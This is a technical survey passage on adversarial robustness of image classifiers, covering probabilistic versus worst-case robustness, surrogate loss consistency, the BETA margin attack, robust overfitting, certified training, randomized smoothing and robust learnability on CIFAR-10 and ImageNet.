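At a budget of 8/255, the learned noise causes up to 19 times as many errors as uniform noise, though far fewer than PGD. But the estimates are not proven lower bounds. Noise that may vary with the image includes noise that is the same for all images as a special case, so its true minimum can't be higher. Its measured values are higher at every budget, so the search missed worse distributions.

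### Attackers do not sample at random

The obvious objection is that an attacker searches for harmful perturbations rather than drawing them at random. Robey and colleagues' network, for example, has 93.77% accuracy under random noise but 0.71% under PGD. On this view, a 1% tolerance lets an attacker choose from the perturbations that the evaluation ignores.

Wang and colleagues reply that probabilistic robustness is meant for a different problem, that of sensor noise, vibration and crude attackers who try random changes. This reply works for natural noise. But crude attackers can retry, so for them it works only if the tolerance is much smaller than one divided by the number of attempts.

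A conservative distribution also partly answers the objection. But Wang and colleagues prove that their measure equals robust accuracy if the set $\mathcal R$ includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation. An evaluator who allows for every possible attacker therefore ends up measuring the worst case. The measure differs from robust accuracy only when there is a reason to exclude these distributions, for example because physical noise always has some spread.

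Each side can concede some applications to the other. Zhao accepts the worst-case view for malicious settings, which would include malware detection and filters for prohibited images. Carlini and colleagues make an exception for settings where attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild. Attacks on a tissue classifier inside a hospital laboratory could be very unlikely, but their consequences would hardly be mild, since a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. If blur and staining are the realistic threats there, a measured failure rate is more useful than robustness to a perturbation that nobody will make.

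It is harder to say which kind of robustness self-driving cars need. Their cameras are exposed to glare and dirt every day but rarely, if ever, to a deliberately altered road sign, which favours measuring failures per mile. But an alteration that fools one car may fool every car with the same network, and a failure rate measured before anyone discovered the alteration would not include those failures.

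## Whether a low expected loss enforces the constraint

Developers who need every example to be robust usually still train on an average loss, because averages are easier to minimise. A low average doesn't guarantee that every example meets the constraint, since a few can still have a high loss. The loss is also an imperfect measure of whether an example meets the constraint, because it is usually cross-entropy, which can be high even when the prediction is right.

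### From an average to every example

The average adversarial zero-one loss over $n$ examples is the number of failures divided by $n$, so an average of exactly zero means that every example meets its constraint:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\big]=0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } \delta\in\Delta.$$

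If each failure counts as a loss of 1, an average loss below $1/n$ over $n$ examples means the constraint holds on every example, because a single failure would raise the average to $1/n$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this threshold is 0.002%. On a finite sample, the two definitions of robustness therefore differ only for classifiers that fail on at least one example. Over a whole data distribution, a classifier with zero expected loss can still fail on a set of inputs with zero probability.

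Cross-entropy is harder to interpret, because its average never quite reaches zero. Markov's inequality limits the number of errors that a given average can hide. Since a misclassified example has a loss of at least $\ln 2$,

$$\text{share of examples misclassified under attack}\;\le\;\frac{\text{mean adversarial cross-entropy}}{\ln 2}.$$

A mean loss of 0.1 allows up to 14.4% of examples to be misclassified. That happens if each misclassified example has a loss of about $\ln 2$, with a wrong label slightly more probable than the correct one, and the rest have almost no loss. A mean loss of 0.6 allows up to 87% to be misclassified, but it also allows none, if every example has a loss of 0.6. Ruling out even one error among 50,000 images would require a mean loss below 0.000014 at the true worst perturbations.

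### Minimising the largest loss

Training can instead minimise the largest loss in the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016), in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, compare the two objectives for ordinary classification, without an attacker. With the adversarial loss $a_i$ of each example, the comparison is between

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i a_i(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_\theta\ \max_i\, a_i(\theta).$$

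If some setting of the weights brings every loss to zero, both problems have the same solutions. But training usually stops at an approximate solution, and the approximate solutions to the two problems differ. If the largest cross-entropy is just below $\ln 2$, the model makes no errors, but an average just below $\ln 2$ still allows errors on almost every example.

The difference matters most for rare kinds of input. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give the example of a face detector that must reject a watermelon, which has the right oval shape and marks that look like eyes. If such cases make up 0.5% of the data, a detector with 99.5% accuracy may get all of them wrong. They prove that a few rare examples can be enough to learn the rare cases if the common examples rule out most candidate classifiers and the remaining bad ones fail on a sizeable share of the rare cases. But the training method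 must fit those few examples, and a low average loss does not ensure this.

Their algorithm changes how often it trains on each example. Half the time it draws an example uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws each example with probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the losses recorded for that example. The weights serve much the same purpose as the multipliers in primal-dual training.

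Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested the method on about 274,000 image crops, with and without faces. It reached zero training error after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still had 0.13% error after 14,000 passes. Test error was 0.14% with the method and 0.35% with ordinary training. Ordinary training slows down because it spends most of its computation on examples the model already classifies correctly. At an error rate of 0.13%, only about one example in 770 is misclassified, so a batch of 64 contains such an example about once in every twelve batches.

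The same focus on hard examples makes the method vulnerable to mislabelled data. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the average loss barely changes, but the largest loss may come from that one photograph, and training will then distort the classifier to fit it. A robustness constraint can make this worse, because the network must also give the wrong label to every allowed perturbation of the photograph. If the dataset also contains a correctly labelled near-duplicate, no classifier can satisfy the constraints on both photographs.

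Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler suggest two remedies. One uses slack variables to let training ignore up to a fixed number of examples. The other trains on a small random subset, in the hope that it contains no mislabelled examples but enough rare ones. In the case they work out, the chance of failure is at most 3%, but only if the rare examples outnumber the mislabelled ones by about 4,600 to one. The face experiment tests neither remedy, because the researchers first removed every crop that an ordinary network had misclassified.

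### When the highest loss is not an error

In adversarial training, the defender changes the weights to lower the cross-entropy, and the attacker changes the input to raise it. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that only the defender should use cross-entropy. Suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so lowering it far enough eliminates errors, but the attacker can raise it without causing an error.

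Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and the attacker has a choice of two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Probability of correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just above 0.001 | 0.001 | Correct | About 6.9 |
| B | Just under 0.5 | Just over 0.5 | Wrong | About 0.69 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, and the evaluation counts the image as robust even though B fools the classifier.

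This can't happen with two classes, because the classifier then errs exactly when the correct label's probability falls below one half, so the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is also the most likely to cause an error. It can happen with three classes, as Robey and colleagues show with a linear classifier. For an input $(x_1,x_2)$, its scores are $-x_2$ for the correct class and $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for the two wrong ones. The image is at $(0,-1)$, where the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and the attacker can move it by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8.

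Cross-entropy is highest at $(0,-0.2)$, where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0. The prediction there is still correct, with a loss of about 0.97. If the attacker moves diagonally to about $(0.57,-0.43)$, the scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the third class wins, although the loss is only about 0.92. The first perturbation raises both wrong classes relative to the correct one, while the second concentrates on one of them.

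A true maximum cross-entropy below $\ln 2$ rules out every adversarial example, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that using cross-entropy for the attacker "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error matters when the maximum is higher, as it must be for the quarter of CIFAR-10 test images on which even the best published classifiers fail under attack.

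### Attacking the margin

The remedy is to let the attacker maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$, the two-level problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\max_{k\neq y}\big[z_k(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the highest gap is positive, $x+\delta^*$ is an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists, so maximising the gap exactly is equivalent to searching for an error. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum (one player's gain is no longer the other's loss).

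Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". It works as follows.

1. For each wrong class, start a separate perturbation.
2. Take gradient steps that raise that class's score relative to the correct one, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest gap and discard the others.

On CIFAR-10 this takes nine searches per image. With 1,000 classes it would take 999, so the attack needs the most computation in the setting where cross-entropy appears worst in the example. The equivalence also assumes that each search finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network may not find.

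BETA evaluated robustness almost as well as AutoAttack. On nine models from the RobustBench leaderboard, its estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster. But one of AutoAttack's components, a targeted attack that also compares class scores, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models with the same number of steps.

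Strong evaluations had therefore largely fixed the problem already. The objection is stronger against evaluations that use only PGD on cross-entropy, including several used to support the training methods in earlier sections. Switching to the margin isn't enough by itself, because the quality of the search also matters. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested networks with both 40-step PGD on the margin and AutoAttack. The margin attack overestimated robust accuracy by 0.7 to 5.0 points compared with AutoAttack.

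### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues also blame the attacker's loss for robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named and measured in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom hurts test accuracy. In adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but after a certain point the network gets worse on attacked test images. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Pushing the average loss on attacked training images towards zero can therefore leave more new images vulnerable.

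Stopping training at the best point recovered most of the lost robustness. Plain adversarial training with early stopping did as well as TRADES, whose published result also came from an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and data augmentation, but none of these alone improved much on early stopping.

Training with BETA nearly removed the decline. The table shows the lowest accuracy that Robey and colleagues measured for each CIFAR-10 network under any of their attacks. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images.

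| Training method | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With early stopping, ten-step BETA leads adversarial training by only 0.7 points in robust accuracy and 1.7 in standard accuracy. Its larger benefit is that developers no longer have to choose when to stop, but training is much slower. One result also counts against the theory. On the last checkpoint of the adversarially trained network, 40-step PGD on cross-entropy, the theoretically wrong objective, lowered accuracy to 39.45%, while ten-step BETA lowered it only to 40.21%. The difference may be due to PGD's extra steps.

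These results don't establish that cross-entropy attacks cause robust overfitting. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a different explanation. Cars and trucks share some features, such as wheels, which help the network rule out the other eight classes but also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Early in training, the network learns these features along with others. Later, it can reduce the loss further only by relying less on them and memorising training images, which harms robustness on new images.

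Wei and colleagues found that networks used more features shared between classes when they were most robust than at the end of training. Their account also explains why soft labels help. A soft label for a car might assign some probability to "truck", so the network has less reason to discard the wheels. Soft labels reduce robust overfitting without giving the attacker a margin loss, which suggests that the attacker's loss isn't the only cause. Two-class problems would test this directly, because cross-entropy and margin attacks have the same best perturbation there. If the attacker's use of cross-entropy instead of a margin loss causes robust overfitting, the overfitting should disappear. Robey and colleagues experimented only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

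Robust overfitting remains unsolved. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training and says that early stopping and weight averaging help only partially. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several competing explanations, including some based on the stability of training and others on the complexity of the function the network has to learn.

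### Surrogates with a guarantee

Statisticians call a surrogate loss like the defender's consistent if, for every data distribution, minimizing its average also minimizes the error rate. For two classes without an attacker, most convex losses are consistent, including the logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy), but no convex loss is consistent when there is an attacker.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give an example in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, so the two labels are equally likely at every point, and the attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, which is the best possible error rate. Now take a classifier with a score of $+1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can always move an example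 to a point where the classifier gets it wrong, so the error rate under attack is 100%. But the scores approach zero as $n$ grows, so the logistic loss under attack approaches its minimum. At $n=100$ the loss is 0.698, compared with a minimum of 0.693.

To prevent this, a loss must discourage scores near zero. If $\phi(m)$ is the loss at margin $m$, the exact condition is

$$\inf_m\;\tfrac12\big[\phi(m)+\phi(-m)\big]<\phi(0).$$

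In words, even when the label is a coin flip, a score that favors either label must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. A convex loss can't satisfy this. The ramp-shaped $\rho$-margin loss does, because it falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to $\rho$ and is flat elsewhere. But that flatness means badly misclassified examples provide no gradient for training, which is the problem surrogate losses were supposed to solve.

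The coin-flip example is unusual, and convex losses work for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, for data with a probability density, convex losses work exactly when the classifier with the lowest adversarial error is essentially unique. For two one-dimensional bell curves of equal width, this requires a perturbation budget smaller than half the distance between their centres.

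The per-example constraint is most relevant when the classes are far enough apart for some classifier to have no adversarial errors. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, shows that the adversarial error is then at most the expected adversarial loss divided by $\phi(0)$. For the logistic loss, $\phi(0)=\ln 2$, so this is the Markov bound again. The lowest achievable loss is also zero in this case, so minimising the loss brings the error rate to zero. A convex surrogate is therefore good enough in principle when the constraint is feasible.

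That conclusion assumes that training can choose any classifier, but in practice training chooses from a limited family, such as networks of a given size. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) proves that even for linear classifiers, no continuous loss is consistent for every distribution. The paper also proves consistency under further conditions, such as the family containing a classifier with the lowest possible surrogate loss.

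Awasthi and colleagues (2023) extend the guarantees to multiclass classification. They assume that some classifier in the family has zero adversarial error, and they show that TRADES can fail even when this holds. They defend the assumption by noting that networks can reach 100% adversarial accuracy when trained on the training and test images together. This suggests the constraint is feasible on those images, but not that it is feasible on every image a network might receive. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves similar bounds for another family of losses.

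Awasthi and colleagues' training method penalizes changes in the scores within the perturbation set. Their largest CIFAR-10 network reached 86.63% standard accuracy with this method and 85.34% with TRADES. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.46%, compared with 57.05% for TRADES. The experiments replaced the ramp-shaped loss with a smooth upper bound, for which the proved limit on the error need not shrink to zero. More than 42% of test images violated the constraint, even with this theoretically motivated surrogate.

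## Whether the constraint can be proved for a given input and for new inputs

An image that survives AutoAttack may still have a harmful perturbation that the attack missed. Adversarial training also relies on attacks, so it minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Knowing that the per-example constraint holds for an input therefore requires a certificate.

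A network can withstand attacks on most test images even when a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, can prove it robust on few or none. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of test images at a budget of 2/255. They then ran a verifier on ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it proved none of them robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed 600 seconds per image for a similar network and certified 1.2% of the first 500. Many of the other images may well be robust, but without proofs we can't tell which ones.

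### Why exact verification is hard

Verifiers mostly handle networks built from ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the set of units at zero were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and its lowest margin over the perturbation set would be easy to find. But a perturbation can switch units on or off, and $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Kolter and Wong, 2017) writes the search for the lowest margin as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every unit, which can mean millions of variables.

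A better search algorithm can't avoid the difficulty in every case, because ReLU networks can encode logic. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, the unit $\max(0,a+b-1)$ outputs 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "$a$ and $b$". One can combine such units, with extra ones to handle fractional inputs, into a network that has an adversarial example exactly when a given logical formula can be true. A verifier that was always fast would therefore quickly decide whether any given formula can be true, which no known method does.

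This result concerns the hardest networks, and a complete verifier, which always finds a proof or a counterexample given enough time, can still be fast on many others. An incomplete verifier saves time by computing only a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input has a certificate. If it is negative, the verifier returns "unknown".

### Interval bounds and convex relaxation

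Interval bound propagation, the bounding method that requires the least computation, replaces the perturbation set with a range for each number in the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer with weights $W$. If every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of its value in $x_0$, each output lies within the matching entry of $|W|\varepsilon$ of its value at $x_0$. Here $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights, and the $\varepsilon$ in the product is a vector with that value in every position.

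Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes:

$$z_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad m=z_1-z_2-0.5.$$

$m$ is the correct class's score minus the other's. At the input $(0.5, 0.4)$, $m$ is $0.9-0.1-0.5=0.3$, so the prediction is correct. The interval calculation for $\varepsilon=0.1$ follows.

1. The inputs range over $x_1\in[0.4,0.6]$ and $x_2\in[0.3,0.5]$.
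2. Their sum lies in $[0.7,1.1]$ and their difference in $[-0.1,0.3]$.
3. The ReLU units leave the first range alone and cut the second to $[0,0.3]$.
4. The margin is therefore at least $0.7-0.3-0.5=-0.1$.

The bound is negative, so it does not certify the prediction, although the prediction is robust. The bound fails because the calculation combines the lowest $z_1$, which requires $x_1=0.4$, with the highest $z_2$, which requires $x_1=0.6$.

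Kolter and Wong's convex relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. A unit whose input $\hat z$ always has the same sign needs no approximation. If $\hat z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, they replace the bent ReLU line with the triangle around it:

$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le\frac{u(\hat z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the example, the third inequality becomes $z_2\le 0.75(x_1-x_2)+0.075$. Substituting it into the margin gives

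$$m\;\ge\;0.25\,x_1+1.75\,x_2-0.575\;\ge\;0.05,$$

where the last step uses the smallest values of both inputs. The bound is now positive, so the input has a certificate.

The true minimum is 0.1, and a complete verifier can find it by treating the two states of the second unit separately. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2-0.5$, which is at least 0.1. If $x_1<x_2$, then $z_2=0$ and the margin is at least 0.2. This method, called branch and bound, splits cases only where the relaxation is too loose to be conclusive. One split is enough here, but 1,000 undecided units could require up to $2^{1000}$ cases.

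Even the relaxed problem is slow to solve exactly for a large network. Kolter and Wong therefore work with its dual, a related maximisation problem in which any allowed solution, even a poor one, gives a valid bound. They find such a solution with one pass through a network similar to the one used to compute gradients. By training on this bound, they obtained an MNIST classifier with a proven test error below 8.4% under any attack that changes each pixel by at most a tenth of its range. Melis and colleagues have since reduced that error to 1.47%.

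### Training a network that can be verified

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, instead of the lower bound that an attack provides. In practice, networks trained on loose interval bounds do better than networks trained on tighter relaxations, apparently because tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. But training on interval bounds alone greatly reduces standard accuracy.

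Recent methods mix the two kinds of bound. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, adds an interval loss to a loss on attacked images. The targets for the attacked images are an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on the unmodified images. The combined loss is not a true upper bound, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the finished network.

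On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% standard accuracy, 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack and almost no certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate. The network trained with AD-CERT had 53.69% standard accuracy, 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy. Its standard accuracy was almost 20 points lower than the teacher's, but its true robust accuracy is known to within one point because it must lie between the certified and AutoAttack figures.

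### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's units. It certifies a new classifier $g$ built from the network $f$, which *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines as

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{k}\;\mathbb P_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big].$$

The classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ outputs most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$, no perturbation with $\ell_2$ norm below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes $g$'s output.

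If the attacker shifts the image by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy images moves in one direction and its spread in all other directions stays the same. Along the direction of the shift, the noisy images follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker moves the curve's centre by $r$.

The worst case for the defender is a network that gives the top label to exactly those noisy images that the shift makes rarest, which are the ones furthest behind the centre. Such a network gives the top label to everything behind some point $t$ and another label to everything beyond it. For the top label to start with probability $p$, the point must be at $t=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. After the shift, the label's probability is

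$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-r}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other network with the same $p$ does at least as well.

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only about 1.5/255, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74.

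Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. Jung and Szyller used 100 noisy copies of an image to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate its probability. They calculated a lower limit for $p$ with 99.9% confidence. If 9,000 of the 10,000 copies get the chosen label, the lower limit is about 0.89 and the radius shrinks from 0.32 to 0.31. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

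A 99.9% confidence level means that, for any one input, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the samples put the limit above the true $p$, which could make the radius too large. Over 10,000 inputs, that allows up to ten such errors on average. Making errors much rarer reduces the radius only slightly. When all 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.80 at the 99.9% level and 0.72 with an error chance of one in a billion. Reaching a radius of 1.6 with the same noise would take roughly 90 billion copies that all agree. Stronger noise also increases the radius for a given $p$, but it hides more of the image from the network.

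### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Several of the best recent results come from networks that limit how fast their scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ moves its list of scores by at most $Lr$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the gap between two scores then changes by at most $\sqrt2\,Lr$, so a prediction with margin $m$ is constant within a radius of

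$$\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $L=1$, the radius is 0.35. The certificate is exact and takes a single pass through the network, but it is useful only if training has kept $L$ small and the margins large. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

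In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to two billion weights. The table compares their results with those of AD-CERT, CC-Dist and SortNet. De Palma's CC-Dist also learns from an adversarially trained teacher. SortNet is an earlier network with a Lipschitz limit suited to the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
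|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% |
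| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The $\ell_2$ figures look much better mainly because the budgets are small. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 network also trained on extra images from a generative model. Without them, a smaller version reached 85.0% standard and 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. De Palma notes that generated images help networks with a Lipschitz limit, so this approach may be able to exceed SortNet's 40.39%.

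All these certificates are deterministic. Randomized smoothing can certify higher accuracy on ImageNet because it can use large pretrained classifiers, with a denoiser that first cleans each noisy copy of the input. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports new best results for this kind of smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the $\ell_2$ norm.

At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is far below the best published classifier's 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Better verifiers alone won't close this gap. AD-CERT's network has only 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, so no verifier could raise its certified accuracy above that.

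### A constant prediction can be wrong

Brau and colleagues note that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the perturbation set. Researchers with a labelled test set can exclude these cases from certified accuracy. In deployment, the true label isn't available, so certified errors can't be distinguished from certified correct predictions.

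In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) distinguishes two definitions of robustness. The first requires the classifier to label the original input correctly and keep the same prediction under every allowed perturbation, while the second requires it to give each perturbed input that input's own true label. The two agree as long as no allowed perturbation changes what the image shows, which is plausible for small changes to CIFAR-10 photographs. This can fail for handwritten digits when larger perturbations are allowed, because a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. A classifier that kept predicting 3 would then mislabel the 8.

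### From test images to new ones

Each certificate covers one input and its perturbations, so certificates for 10,000 test images prove nothing about the next image. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that certified accuracy estimates the probability that a random new input will get a correct label and a certificate. For AD-CERT at 8/255, the estimate is 35.84%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Although each proof covers every perturbation of its input, the guarantee for new inputs is an average over examples. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test images, and an attacker who chooses the image can violate that assumption.

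Mu and Lim conclude that the probability might as well be the basic measure. Their "Tower robustness", named after the tower law for averages of averages, is accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs, which is the mildest of the three levels. Certified accuracy can't exceed it in expectation, because a correctly classified image with a certificate gets the right label under every perturbation. For images without a certificate, Mu and Lim sample random perturbations and bound the failure rate with an exact binomial test.

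Of the six CIFAR-10 networks compared, the one trained with Robey and colleagues' tolerance-based method had the highest guaranteed Tower robustness, above 90.6%. Adversarial training reached slightly over 80%, and a network from certified training was among the lowest. The ranking makes sense for accidental noise but is a poor guide to security, because the top-ranked method gives almost no protection against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10.

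Mu and Lim also argue that nobody can know in advance whether a new input has adversarial examples. That is true, but once the input arrives, the system can run a verifier on it and decide whether to answer.

### Rejecting inputs without a certificate

Kolter and Wong propose a check in which the system computes its prediction for the incoming image $x'$, then tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget would change it. If the proof fails, the system rejects the image or passes it to a person.

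The check works because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker made $x'$ by changing an image $x$ within the budget, then $x$ is also within the budget of $x'$, so a certificate for $x'$ implies that the classifier gives $x$ the same label. If that label is correct for $x$, it is also correct for $x'$, so no adversarial example made from a correctly classified image can pass the check. With randomized smoothing, this holds up to the stated confidence.

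Rejecting inputs without a certificate reduces coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers. AD-CERT's network correctly classifies 53.69% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images but has certificates for only 35.84% at 8/255, so the check would reject a third of its correct answers. At 2/255 it would reject 18% of them. It would reject nearly everything for an adversarially trained network, which verifiers can rarely handle. The time the check takes also depends on the method, since a Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network while branch and bound may take minutes.

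An attacker can also cause rejections. To be sure that an image still passes after any change of size $\varepsilon$, the system needs a certified radius of $2\varepsilon$ around the original, because the changed image must itself have a certified radius of $\varepsilon$. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. With an attack budget of 36/255, its network would accept and correctly classify 81.7% of unmodified images, but the attacker might be able to force a rejection for 13.1% of all images. This may be acceptable for a photo filter that sends rejected uploads to a moderator, but a self-driving car has to interpret the road even when its network rejects an image.

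### Whether training can guarantee robustness on new inputs

Another way to cover new inputs is to use learning theory to prove that low error on enough training examples leads to low error in general. For ordinary classification, this works if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in the set can label in every possible way. The learner can then pick the classifier in the set with the fewest training errors. Theorists call this proper learning because the chosen classifier belongs to the original set. Training a network with a fixed architecture is also proper learning.

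Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that proper learning, where the learner must return a classifier from a given set, can fail when there is an attacker, even if the set has a VC dimension of 1. They also showed that any set with a finite VC dimension can be learned robustly if the learner may return a classifier outside it, such as a majority vote of several classifiers.

The failure can arise with just 300 images that all have the same correct label. Each classifier in the set labels them correctly but has a tiny region of harmful perturbations near exactly 100 of them, and there is one classifier for every choice of 100. No two classifiers share a harmful region, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. If only 200 of the images ever occur in practice, one classifier is robust on all of them.

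A learner who has seen 100 of those images can rule out every classifier that is vulnerable on them. Each remaining classifier is vulnerable on 100 of the 200 images the learner hasn't seen, and the learner can't tell which half of those 200 occur. On average, the classifier it chooses will be vulnerable on 50 of the 200 images that do occur, a robust error of 25%. A classifier that always gives the one correct label would be perfectly robust, but it isn't in the set. In larger versions of the example, the learner fails even with larger training sets.

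*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) shows that weakening the requirement with Robey and colleagues' tolerance doesn't help in general. With a 1% tolerance, one can give every classifier a shared region that contains 1% of the harmful perturbations allowed near each image. The tiny extra regions then decide whether a classifier exceeds the tolerance, and the same failure occurs. Raman and colleagues prove this for every tolerance below 100%. Robey and colleagues had found sets of classifiers for which a tolerance reduces the number of examples needed, so the benefit depends on the set of classifiers.

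Proper learning becomes possible for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension if the loss changes gradually with the share of harmful perturbations. Missing a tiny region of harmful perturbations then changes the loss only slightly, so the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who searches for that region. Other researchers keep the worst-case loss but compare the learner with the best classifier for a slightly larger perturbation budget, which can also make proper learning possible under certain assumptions.

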